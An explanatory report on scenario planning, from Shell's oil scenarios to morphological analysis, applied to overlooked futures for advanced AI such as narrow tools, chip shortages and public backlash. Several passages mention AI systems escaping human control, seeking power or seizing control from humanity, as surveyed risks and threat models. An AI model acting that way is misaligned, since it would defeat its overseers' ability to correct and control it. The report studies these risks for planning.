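# Less-explored scenarios for advanced AI, and how planning can take unlikely futures into account

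## What forecasts and scenarios are for, and how Shell used them

Planners who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) use both forecasts and scenarios. A forecast is a checkable statement of how likely an event is or when it will happen. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, written to help people prepare and not as a prediction. Most public argument about advanced AI concerns forecasts of a single event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Other futures get far less attention, such as one in which AI remains a large collection of specialised tools, or one in which a war cuts off the supply of chips for years. Military and business planners faced a similar problem decades ago. From the 1950s on, they developed scenario planning, in which an organisation tests its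 decisions against several contrasting scenarios instead of one expected future.

A future is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if someone can describe a believable chain of causes leading to it from the present, and probable if it is more likely than the alternatives. Plausibility depends partly on the listener, as the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener argued in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* in 1967. They wrote that history takes turns that most observers would have found implausible beforehand, and sometimes still find implausible afterwards. They valued plausibility in a scenario but warned planners not to consider only plausible cases.

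Whether a future is likely is a separate question from whether anyone has studied it, though people often confuse the two. In January 1971, planners at the oil company Shell wrote a paper on how the payments that producing countries demanded for their crude oil would probably change. Jefferson, who later became Shell's chief economist, writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the planners apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. Prices quadrupled in the crisis that began in October 1973. The paper had left out a price of ten dollars altogether, rather than giving it a low probability. In this report, a "less-explored scenario" is a future for AI that major forecasts and scenario sets omit or barely develop, whether or not it is unlikely.

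A wild card is an event that people judge to have low probability and large effects. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies and two partner organisations defined the term in 1992, and the American futurist John L. Petersen popularised it with his book *Out of the Blue* later in the decade. Under this definition, someone must have judged the event unlikely, so a future that nobody has examined cannot yet count as a wild card. The definition also suggests one big event, and the futurist Marcus Barber objected that a series of smaller ones can overwhelm an organisation just as thoroughly. Deep uncertainty goes further, describing situations in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes.

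Most AI forecasts concern a date, a test score or the length of task an AI can complete. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus put the arrival of the first general AI system at October 2032. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. Test scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and they can depend heavily on the software around the model. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. For task length, the evaluation group METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In May, METR said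 its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. These disagreements are large, but they are mostly about how far and how fast AI has advanced in a single direction.

### From nuclear war to oil

Kahn worked at RAND, a research organisation that served the American military, and became famous for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, in that book he constructed hypothetical nuclear wars, estimated the casualties, and then considered how ordinary survivors would live and rebuild. He left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which sold RAND's methods to corporations. In *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, Turnbull (2022) found from archival research that Shell was an early client.

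Kahn and Wiener favoured stories for practical reasons. A story makes the analyst deal with details that an abstract argument lets him skip, and it can stand in for a case history when there are few real cases. It also counters what they called "carry-over" thinking, the habit of projecting today's conditions onto a year that everyone agrees will be different. But they cautioned that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they focus on and may do little or nothing for the rest, which matters a good deal for AI.

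*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) reports that by the end of the 1960s many corporate planners distrusted their forecasts, which extended recent economic data and left out political and social change. Pierre Wack, the French economist who became Shell's best-known planner, argued in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are right often enough that people come to trust them, and then they fail at turning points. His example was American economic forecasting after 1970. The best-known forecasters did well for more than half of the period but made large errors on four occasions, nearly all around recessions or a jump in inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for the American economy was 2.1% growth in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

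Shell's planning system, Unified Planning Machinery, looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Studies in the late 1960s that looked further ahead had already pointed to trouble, because power in the oil market was about to shift from buyers, who had long held it, to sellers. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, tried Kahn's approach on a local problem. He took two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, and combined them into four scenarios. He was disappointed, because combining obvious uncertainties gave managers a set of obvious and conflicting strategies and no help in choosing among them.

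Wack joined the London planning group in 1971, where Ted Newland and Jimmy Davidson had begun the work. Davidson wanted someone who could hold the attention of senior executives, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). The group's first set of four scenarios also made little impression. Wack thought this was because they offered managers only raw uncertainty. He didn't think the managers were timid, since they routinely risked millions on drilling, but they could judge those risks using theories and comparisons from geology.

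The work changed when Wack's team began to distinguish uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. Wack gave the example of heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows of it can predict that the flood will reach the foothills in about two days and the cities of the plain some days later. To find predetermined elements in oil, his team examined what each producing country would want. World demand was rising fast and spare capacity was running out, so the extra oil had to come from the Persian Gulf. But Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would then be worth more to it than money in a bank. Iran's reserves would start to fall, which gave it a reason to seek higher prices instead of higher output. By Wack's account, no country had both ample reserves and ample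 capacity to absorb the revenue. A shortage was therefore coming, but its timing and governments' responses were still uncertain.

In September 1972 the team showed top management six scenarios in two families. The A family included an oil disruption in 1975, when a price agreement between the companies and the producers was due for renegotiation. The B family tested the managers' belief that supply would be sufficient. One B scenario, which became known as "three miracles", required huge oil discoveries everywhere, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident while the world had no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. With four such provinces and independent chances, the probability of all four doing so would have been 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. Managers who worked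 through the scenario stopped believing in it, although it was still possible.

Management adopted scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and decided to warn the governments of the main consuming countries. Wack thought he had succeeded, but within months he concluded that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. The 1973 version therefore made the disruption the expected case and spelled out what it meant for each part of the business. Exploration managers would lose most of their concessions, while refiners and marketers would be in a low-growth industry. The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could measure how much they would regret having prepared too early. The embargo began in October. Wack credited the scenarios with giving Shell's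 scattered companies a shared picture of the new market, and with encouraging the group to decentralise further, which let it adjust faster.

### How much did Shell foresee?

The documents support a weaker claim than the one in Shell's anniversary book (2013), which says the company's decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it." The scenarios had the direction and the mechanism right, but they placed the disruption about two years late and put the price much too low. Jefferson reports that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, in the one called "Energy Crisis". He had guessed $10 to $12 when Shell's chairman asked him, and says the rise turned out as he had expected.

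The two insiders disagree on other points. Wack wrote that simulating the oil shock at different phases of the business cycle had led Shell to prepare for a far more serious downturn than it would otherwise have expected. Jefferson, who arrived in January 1974, found the growth and inflation estimates circulating then too optimistic, and recalls that the damage exceeded what Shell's operating companies had anticipated. Wack dated his image of the oil market as a river entering "the rapids" to the 1973 scenarios. Jefferson dates the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo, and credits a colleague, Gareth Price, with coining it. Both men wrote from memory about work in which they had a stake, but Jefferson names a document for his date, which suggests that the 1973 warning was a little less developed than the version business schools teach.

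The scenarios also lost Shell money. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the world's energy, and Davidson later said the planners' work had led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a maker of nuclear reactors. Shell had left the venture by 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Histories of scenario planning that count 1973 as a success should also count this purchase as a failure.

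It is harder to settle whether the exercise changed what Shell did. According to Turnbull's summary, Fosbrook doubts that it much affected the company's operating strategy and regards the famous version as largely a product of business education and later self-promotion. Turnbull accepts much of this, but he finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company, and in British government files that they influenced Edward Heath's government. He also finds that Shell urged consuming countries to save energy partly because this would weaken the case for nationalising oil. Other oil companies were warning governments about shortages too, and Madureira credits the American official James Akins, alongside Wack and Newland, with having guessed what was coming. The profit from the scenarios is unknown because there is no comparable company that planned by forecasts alone. Probably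 the most reliable fact in the story is that two-thirds of Shell's decision centres carried on as before, since it comes from Wack, who had the most reason to claim otherwise.

### The two-axis method

Most organisations now learn a version of scenario planning that resembles Wack's French experiment more than the country-by-country research that followed it. To see the steps, suppose a health ministry has to decide how many radiologists to start training, whose careers will begin in about ten years.

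1. The planners name the focal decision. Miesing and Van Ness (2007), in *Exercise*, a classroom version of the method, have each team cut a list of strategy questions down to one "Big Question". Here it is the number of training places.
2. They list the driving forces, meaning anything that could change the right answer. The ministry writes down how fast AI improves, how many firms supply it, whether chips stay available, whether hospitals use one general system or many narrow tools, and whether the law requires a doctor to sign off every scan.
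3. They choose two critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. An ageing population matters too, but its course is fairly well known, so it goes into every story. The ministry picks the pace of AI and the number of suppliers.
4. They cross the two to make a square with four corners and write a story for each: fast progress with few suppliers, fast with many, slow with few, slow with many. Then they ask how 500 training places, or 2,000, would turn out in each.
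5. They name signposts, observable developments that would show which scenario is becoming more likely. If insurers stopped asking for a human reading of routine scans, the ministry might take it as a sign of one of the fast corners.

The square is easy to explain and remember, and it gets busy people to consider four futures when they might have considered only one. But the ministry's list had five factors. With only two settings for each, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Each story fixes one setting for every factor, so the four stories cover at most 4 of the 32. With three settings each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the four stories cover less than 2% of them. Some of the missing combinations contradict themselves, so nothing is lost by leaving them out. Morphological analysis is a technique for finding and removing these.

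The more serious problem is that writers tend to leave the three factors that did not become axes as they are today in all four stories. The ministry would then test its decision only in worlds where chips arrive on time. A shortage would be missing because it never came up, like ten-dollar oil in 1971, rather than because anyone had judged it unlikely.

A common rule of thumb further narrows the range of futures considered. According to *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, several guides, including those by the scenario planners Peter Schwartz and Thomas Chermack, recommend that scenarios be about equally probable. A set at 25%, 35% and 40% meets this rule, while a set at 1%, 10% and 89% does not. The rule stops managers from planning for the most likely scenario and ignoring the others, but following it strictly leaves no room for a wild card. Practice varies, and *The Current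 State of Scenario Development* (2007), a review of techniques, expects a set of scenarios to range from the expected future to the wild card.

### Do scenarios change anyone's mind?

The Shell case can prove little, so experiments are a better source of evidence, but there are few of them. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a literature search that found three, all with students as subjects.

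Schoemaker ran the earliest experiment, in 1993. His MBA students made estimates on strategic questions they chose themselves, such as a firm's market share, and gave a range around each to show how sure they were. After working with scenarios they widened the ranges, which meant they were less confident. He suggested that scenarios use one bias to offset another. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of its parts, and he thought this bias makes a vivid story persuasive enough to reduce their overconfidence. Kuhn and Sniezek found the reverse in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew their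 subject better. Either difference might explain the conflict. In the third experiment, in 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a question was framed and more satisfied with their decisions, though greater satisfaction doesn't show that they decided better.

Phadnis and colleagues then tested experts on real decisions. American transport agencies were considering investments with a 30-year horizon in roads, railways and ports, and invited carriers, shippers, planners and others to one-day workshops. The researchers had built four scenarios with the two-axis method. Each expert answered a questionnaire, worked through one scenario in a group and answered again. The experts then heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios and answered a third time.

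Scenarios made some experts more confident and others less, so average confidence barely changed. At an ocean port, where the experts judged 15 investments, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 at the end, on a scale where 1 is certainty, even though 198 of the 285 individual judgements had changed. At a state transport department, 189 of 343 judgements changed, but the overall spread of confidence showed no significant difference.

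Experts who read a single, randomly assigned scenario about the next 30 years tended to move towards the investments that were useful in that scenario. Where the group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements at the port moved in the investment's favour, compared with 47% across all changed judgements. Where the group had voted it wasteful, 69% moved against it, compared with 53% overall. Some agreement is to be expected, because the same people cast the votes and filled in the questionnaires. People who had been certain at the start changed 37% of their judgements, compared with an average of 71%.

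The third workshop, at a federal agency, asked 27 experts how firmly to commit money to 13 types of infrastructure. Before they used the scenarios, 65% of their answers favoured the least flexible option, funding specific projects immediately. Afterwards 50% did, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This result best supports scenario planning, since keeping options open is sensible when the future is uncertain, but the evidence has weaknesses. The statistical test treated 351 answers as independent although they came from 27 people, so the finding is probably less certain than the test suggests. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice, and a day's discussion of flexibility might have had the same effect without scenarios. The experts also bore no responsibility for the outcome and used the scenarios only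 once, whereas Shell's managers have worked with theirs for decades.

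## How to find AI futures that nobody has described

The health ministry's four stories covered at most 4 of 32 combinations, and the ministry had to pick its two axes before it could see what it was leaving out. In morphological analysis, planners instead list the possible states of every factor, form all the combinations, and only then remove those whose states contradict each other. The remaining combinations should include futures that nobody on the team would have thought of. The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed the method for problems that have many dimensions and are hard to measure.

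Suppose the ministry keeps four factors and gives each of them three states:

- AI progress is stalled, steady or fast.
- One firm supplies the hospitals, or a few do, or many.
- Chips are plentiful, scarce or unobtainable.
- The law requires a doctor to read every scan, only the doubtful ones, or none.

A scenario takes one state from each line, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The planners check which pairs of states can occur together, so they don't have to read all 81. Ritchey, who developed the method further, calls this step cross-consistency assessment. Four factors make 6 pairs of factors, and each of those contains 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, so there are 54 checks. Say the planners decide that fast progress cannot go with unobtainable chips. The suppliers and the law can each still be in any of three states, so this removes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. Then they rule out having many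 suppliers when chips are unobtainable, because that many could not survive. That pair also covers 9 combinations, but the first decision already removed 3 of them, so 66 remain.

Checking pairs saves little work in a problem this small. But as the number of factors grows, the number of pairs rises much more slowly than the number of combinations. With 14 factors of three or four states each, there are about a thousand pairs to check and more than 15 million combinations.

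Deciding what counts as a contradiction is difficult. Progress could stay fast without new chips if researchers found a much more efficient way to use the old ones, so the ministry's first exclusion is a guess about likelihood, as is its second. Both remove futures that could happen, and nobody will write a story about a combination that isn't on the list. Checking in pairs can also miss a contradiction that appears only when three states are combined. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join three or more items, for tracing how AI risks act together.

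### Kilian's 15 million combinations

Kyle Kilian applied the method to AI as a graduate student, hoping to find combinations that other scenario work had missed. In a call for volunteers, *AI Alternative Futures*, he asked people to rate single elements of a scenario instead of whole scenarios. Someone who would never imagine a slow, isolated path to advanced AI can still rate slowness and isolation separately, and the researcher can combine them afterwards. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, all at the National Intelligence University in the United States, published the results in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

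The paper splits the future of AI into 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology: how capable it becomes, how suddenly, how widely it spreads, when it arrives, what speeds it up, and whether present methods are enough. Three concern competition and danger, and the other five cover safety techniques, governance, and who builds the first advanced system and where. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. The conditions for competition, for example, are cooperation, isolation, monopoly by a few companies, and an arms race. Choosing one condition from each dimension gives 15,116,544 combinations. The paper counts 47 conditions, but this number of combinations implies 46.

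The researchers recruited respondents from universities, AI companies, organisations that study existential risk, online forums and a conference. They received 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much it would affect security and society. Many experts found the impact questions hard to answer with confidence, which may explain why fewer people completed that survey. Kilian had warned volunteers that these questions were vague, and in the comments he called the whole survey "rather ambiguous". The published definitions support his description, since the one for the longest time frame, more than 50 years, puts the arrival of advanced AI before 2040, presumably because of a copying error.

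On a scale from 0 to 1, the arrival of advanced AI in 20 to 40 years had an average likelihood of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for arrival after more than 40 years and 0.42 for arrival within 20 years. These numbers are better read as scores for how plausible each condition seemed than as probabilities, because they add up to 1.51 and advanced AI can first arrive in only one of the three periods. A fast take-off, in which a human-level system improves itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, scored 0.45 for likelihood and 0.88 for impact. AI systems that seek power scored 0.65 for likelihood and 0.84 for impact, which surprised the researchers.

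Kilian and colleagues then scored each pair of conditions by averaging their two likelihood ratings. AGI had a rating of 0.51, and a competitive take-off, in which governments and companies race for advanced AI, had 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. This rates the pair as more likely than AGI alone, which is the conjunction fallacy. If the ratings were probabilities, the pair could not exceed 0.51, and it would be about 0.28 if the two conditions were independent. Averaging also ignores whether two conditions are likely to occur together. A fast take-off paired with an arrival more than 40 years away would score 0.44, although Kilian and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two.

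The consistency check seems to have done very little, though it should have caught at least some awkward pairs. The final analysis used 1,120 pairs. The 14 dimensions allow 981 pairs of conditions from different dimensions, or 1,119 if the paper's separate list of three superintelligence scenarios counts as a fifteenth dimension. So the researchers probably removed only duplicates and pairs from within a single dimension.

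To turn the pairs into scenarios, they used k-means, a standard algorithm that groups items with similar numbers and lets the user choose how many groups to make. They chose four. The numbers were the likelihood and impact scores, so each group contains pairs that respondents thought about equally likely and equally serious, whether or not they would occur together. The researchers matched each condition to one of the groups and wrote a story for each:

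- In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward, the big AI companies lose their global lead, and scientists outside them find a new approach. Advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- In *Accelerating Change*, a few technology companies grow more powerful than many states. Advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
- In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, general ability emerges in the same period from many communicating systems.
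- In *Emergence*, a sudden take-off happens outside the West before 2042, during an arms race.

Little of this was new, even in 2022. The researchers thought the second and third stories fitted the direction AI was already taking. They traced the third to a framework Eric Drexler published in 2019, and fast take-off to earlier work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Balancing Act* comes closest to a neglected future. *Accelerating Change* has some unusual details, such as progress that comes mainly from giving AI a real or simulated body, and safety standards that hold up despite international rivalry. These details come from conditions negatively correlated with the story's main ones, which is the kind of mixture Kilian was looking for.

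The scenarios also depend on who was surveyed. The paper notes a strong Western bias among the respondents and says the bias is likely to show in the scenarios. It may already show in the network analysis, which divided the conditions into two communities according to how their ratings moved together. One community contained development in the Asia-Pacific region, weak governance, an arms race and a fast take-off. The other contained development in the United States or Western Europe, cooperation and strong governance. A survey of Chinese researchers might have reversed the regions. The respondents' favoured window for advanced AI, 2042 to 2062, also looks late compared with this summer's Metaculus forecast of October 2032.

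### From 512 futures to ten

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, ran a more careful exercise between August 2024 and April 2025 to develop scenarios for policymakers. It chose morphological analysis partly because Norway had used it in security planning, and the British government published AI scenarios built with the same method during the project.

The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, though its published tables list only 22. It then looked for parameters in the middle of the chain of causes. It dropped those it considered "upstream", which matter mainly through their effect on something else, and those it considered "downstream", which mostly follow from something else. Nine remained, each phrased so that the answer is yes or no:

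1. Can AI agents reliably carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs?
2. Can AI make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster?
3. Are the safeguards on closed models and biological design tools good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
4. Does anyone know how to keep AI systems aligned with their developer's goals when people can no longer judge the systems' work?
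5. Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
6. Is any single developer at least a year ahead of its competitors?
7. Can anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations?
8. Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage through AI?
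9. Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed on binding limits to advanced AI?

Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG published four rules for removing some of them.

| What CFG removed | CFG's reason | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less when AI is less capable | 128 |
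| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no international agreement | The two leads cannot both hold without an agreement | 64 |
| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy | 128 |
| A US–China state race without automated AI research | Governments would probably not race without very rapid gains | 128 |

The rules overlap, so the easiest way to count the remaining combinations is to multiply the number allowed in each group of variables. The rules allow 5 combinations for research, alignment and state rivalry, 7 for front-runner, American lead and agreement, 3 for open models and safeguards, and 2 for agents, which gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 in total. The rules cut the set by a factor of about 2.4, and the team had to use judgement to cut it by another factor of 21, to ten.

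The rules depend heavily on judgement, and they remove far more slow futures than fast ones. Before the four rules were applied, there were 256 slow combinations, which lacked automated AI research, and 256 fast ones, which had it. Only 42 of the slow ones remain, compared with 168 of the fast ones. All 42 have a working method for aligning very advanced AI, and none has a US–China state race. Taken literally, the first rule even removes the world of April 2025, which had neither automated research nor scalable alignment. CFG presumably meant that alignment makes little difference in a slow world, but then it should have merged the two cases into one that leaves the alignment question open. The fourth rule is also debatable, since a government might start a race because it expects automated research and doesn't want to be second.

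The second rule comes closest to ruling out a logical contradiction, but CFG defines the narrow American lead in two opposite ways. Its list of parameters puts the American leader less than a year ahead of China, while its explanation of the rule puts the United States at least a year ahead. Under the first definition, an American company with a year's lead over everyone would be a contradiction, but a Chinese company with that lead would not, because the best American developer would be behind and therefore less than a year ahead. The rule still removes every world with such a Chinese lead and no international agreement. Under the second definition, it removes worlds in which an American company is far ahead, which aren't contradictory either.

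Finally, the team grouped the remaining combinations by their overall story and asked which groups policymakers most needed to see. For example, it treated a US–China conflict as essential, then asked whether open models or better alignment would change that story's implications for decisions. If not, it merged the variation into other scenarios. CFG says in one place that it had no fixed number of scenarios in mind and in another that it wanted no more than ten. Either way, the number reflects how much a busy reader can take in.

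CFG's *The future of AI* presents five final scenarios, each with two endings. In *Plateau*, progress stalls and AI settles into useful but narrow applications. In *Big AI*, a few companies control capable agents. These two scenarios partly offset the rules' bias towards fast progress. The other three are *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*. Although the project considered nine dimensions, CFG introduces all five scenarios with just two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or spread among competitors.

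### What CFG left out, and its defence

Several dramatic possibilities disappeared before the team formed any combinations, because it classed them as upstream:

- a public backlash, in which more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese want AI progress to stop completely
- a belief among at least half of Americans that AI systems are conscious
- a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan that disrupts the supply of AI chips
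- a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month

CFG didn't call any of these unlikely. It reasoned that their main effects would show up in the parameters it kept. A backlash would make an international agreement more likely, and a sudden take-off would make misaligned AI more likely.

This is a reasonable way to avoid double counting. If backlash and agreement usually come together, treating them as separate questions adds combinations without adding much variety. But the same answer can have very different causes. "No automated AI research" covers worlds where the technology has reached its limits, where voters have forced governments to stop it, and where a war has destroyed the chip factories. A minister would need a different plan for each. And if half of all Americans believed AI systems were conscious, courts and employers would have to respond whether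 or not any treaty followed.

Upstream causes can return when someone writes the story, because the writer has to explain how its world came about. The invasion of Taiwan returned this way in *Hot War*, one of the endings of *Arms Race*. But there it is part of a superpower conflict, so the set of scenarios doesn't test a plan against a chip shortage that happens without a race. As Kahn and Wiener warned, scenarios may do little for the possibilities they don't dramatise.

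CFG gives different reasons for leaving out scenarios with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. It says that misuse matters more for policy and that it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, "not because it is unlikely". However, its notation for the rule removes the reverse case, open models with inadequate safeguards. The total number of scenarios is 210 either way. Neither version fully captures CFG's intention, because the safeguards parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, so it doesn't show whether anyone is misusing open models.

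The two endings of *Plateau* show the effect of this exclusion. In *A bright winter*, companies release older or smaller models, people adapt them to local languages and needs, and crime rises without catastrophe. In *Decentralised mayhem*, a company releases a model that rivals the best closed one, hackers strip out its protections, and a wave of automated attacks follows. Neither ending describes a future in which a model that strong becomes public and society copes. A policymaker who read only these two endings might conclude that banning strong open models would sacrifice only some innovation, and the exercise couldn't show otherwise without that future for comparison.

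The authors wanted scenarios that would help people make decisions, and they say that judgements of plausibility and relevance vary from person to person. They don't claim that others could repeat their process, and they concede that the grouping lost some nuance. They decided against giving probabilities because they wanted readers to think about what could lead to each future instead of which was most likely. They consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government to find their blind spots, leaving out people with direct ties to industry.

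The experts' comments led CFG to give *Arms Race* a second ending. The first version assumed that competition between states would end in acute conflict, and some experts thought a long, tense standoff was just as believable. But the experts were commenting on drafts of scenarios the team had already chosen, and it is easier to spot a mistake in a draft than to notice that a scenario is missing. Several came from organisations that write AI scenarios themselves, including the AI Futures Project and Convergence Analysis, so they probably shared some of the team's assumptions. CFG admits that the group of experts may have underrepresented some views.

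All five published scenarios would be familiar to anyone who follows debates about AI, so the exercise did little to uncover undescribed futures. The rules CFG published are more valuable, because outsiders can use them to redo the count and ask about any combination that was left out.

### Open lists

Writing a list takes much less work. *60+ Possible Futures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains 73 short descriptions of possible futures with or without AGI. Its author invited readers to suggest more and promised to add any that didn't substantially overlap with an existing entry and had at least a 0.01% chance of happening, in the author's estimate.

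That is one chance in 10,000, so the threshold keeps out very little. Even 73 separate futures at exactly 0.01% each would total only 0.73% probability. The list includes aliens who melt every computer just before AGI arrives, and a reader's suggestion of an AI that adopts a major religion and devotes itself to theology. It also includes 22 futures in which AGI never arrives. In some, people ban it, and in others they go extinct first or turn out not to be clever enough to build it. CFG's parameters had no separate place for that last possibility.

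The low bar makes the list a useful check on a more formal exercise. A planning team could read it in half an hour and ask which entries its own method could never have produced. But most entries are only a few sentences long and describe an end state, with little on how the world would get there. They are therefore possible but not yet plausible, and a planner can't derive signposts from them.

The rule against overlap also has the drawback of favouring pure types. One commenter suggested that the real future would be a hybrid, such as AGI developing alongside human enhancement, amid regulatory struggles and close calls, with some people left behind and others living in simulations. Morphological analysis produces such mixtures automatically, whereas a list includes them only if someone thinks of them. One respondent praised the list as a good exercise for people who give a very high probability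 to a single scenario, and that may be its best use.

### Working backwards from a bad outcome

The other easy method is to assume that things have gone wrong and ask how. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, did this in his July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He asked readers to imagine that the transition to AGI goes very badly for the United States or for humanity in the next decade or so, and then looked for explanations.

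Four of Barak's five families of explanation are familiar: people use AI to cause a catastrophe, AI escapes human control, a few people seize power, or authoritarian countries gain the upper hand. He calls the fifth a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine and no single event is to blame. He compares it to the First World War, which no participant had intended to become a four-year global conflict. He thinks this is the most likely way for AGI to turn out badly, though he expects things to go well on balance.

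He sketches one such mess. The public blames AI, fairly or not, for heavy job losses and turns against it. Data-centre construction slows, so computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and restricts the newest models to use inside the laboratories and for national security. Rumours spread about what these models can do. China stops releasing open models and begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

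Two causes in this chain, job losses and public backlash, are among the factors that CFG cut before it formed any combinations. Working backwards makes them easy to include, because an explanation can start with causes as early as it needs to. It also puts the steps in order. A morphological table can show that a backlash and an arms race both happened, but not that the backlash led to the shortage that helped cause the race.

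Engineers have a formal version of this called a fault tree. The analyst puts the failure at the top and branches downwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) does this for a superintelligent AI that seizes control from humanity, and adds points where people could intervene. Drawing the tree makes it harder to skip a step, and an analyst who has a probability for each event can calculate the overall risk. But the model takes its structure from earlier writing on the subject, so it mostly organises dangers that people had already described.

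Barak's essay has a related weakness. Its "hot mess" category includes anything the other four families miss, and he says it is unpredictable. The category shows that an unexplored area exists, but someone still has to write each future in it, and Barak wrote one. He also starts from disaster, so he never looks for good or merely strange futures. Neither his exercise nor CFG's would include a world with powerful open models and little misuse.

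By comparing failures, he finds that a remedy for one can contribute to another. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder, but it also concentrates power in fewer hands. Spreading access widely does the reverse. In his sketch, the United States restricts access in response to a real terrorist attack, and the restrictions help create the secrecy in which two governments frighten each other into war. A planner who had studied only the attack would probably have recommended those restrictions.

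## Advanced AI as many tools or many agents, without one general system

The health ministry's four stories would probably not have distinguished between hospitals using a single general AI system and hospitals using many narrow tools. AGI forecasters similarly take a single general system for granted when they ask when a system will become generally capable. Two less-explored scenarios drop that assumption. In one, specialised tools that do little unprompted provide most of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. In the other, many AI agents divide up work and are generally capable as a group, although no single agent is. AI becomes very capable in both, unlike in scenarios such as CFG's *Plateau*.

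### Drexler's AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the best-known version of the many-tools future at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that writers on advanced AI usually imagined a mind pursuing goals, an idea they had borrowed from idealised models of human decision makers. Companies were instead selling a growing set of AI services, such as translation and image recognition. Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of chemistry, law and history, but it would still only take in one text, produce another and stop, so nobody would gain anything by giving it long-term plans.

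Drexler's main argument is that a collection of such services could become general. If AI keeps advancing, people will be able to automate more and more human tasks. AI research consists of such tasks, so they will automate it too, and each improvement will speed up the next. Eventually some services will develop new ones whenever a customer needs something that no existing service can do. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence". He called the result comprehensive AI services because the services together would cover every task, as a single general system would.

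In this scenario, AI still improves AI, but it does so across a whole industry rather than inside a program that rewrites its own code. Developers can separate building AI from using it. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to be able to design better cars. Its maker can pool driving data from the whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it, and then send it to the cars. Drexler's case for safety depends heavily on this separation, because a tester can examine a stable product before release but can't do the same for an agent that will keep changing itself afterward.

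The argument shows that a general agent isn't necessary, which is weaker than showing that nobody will build one. Drexler described his model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so he was partly recommending this future as well as expecting it. He warned that services could empower criminals, lead to addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also thought researchers needed to study how to stop combined services from behaving like an agent.

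### What a future of tools would need

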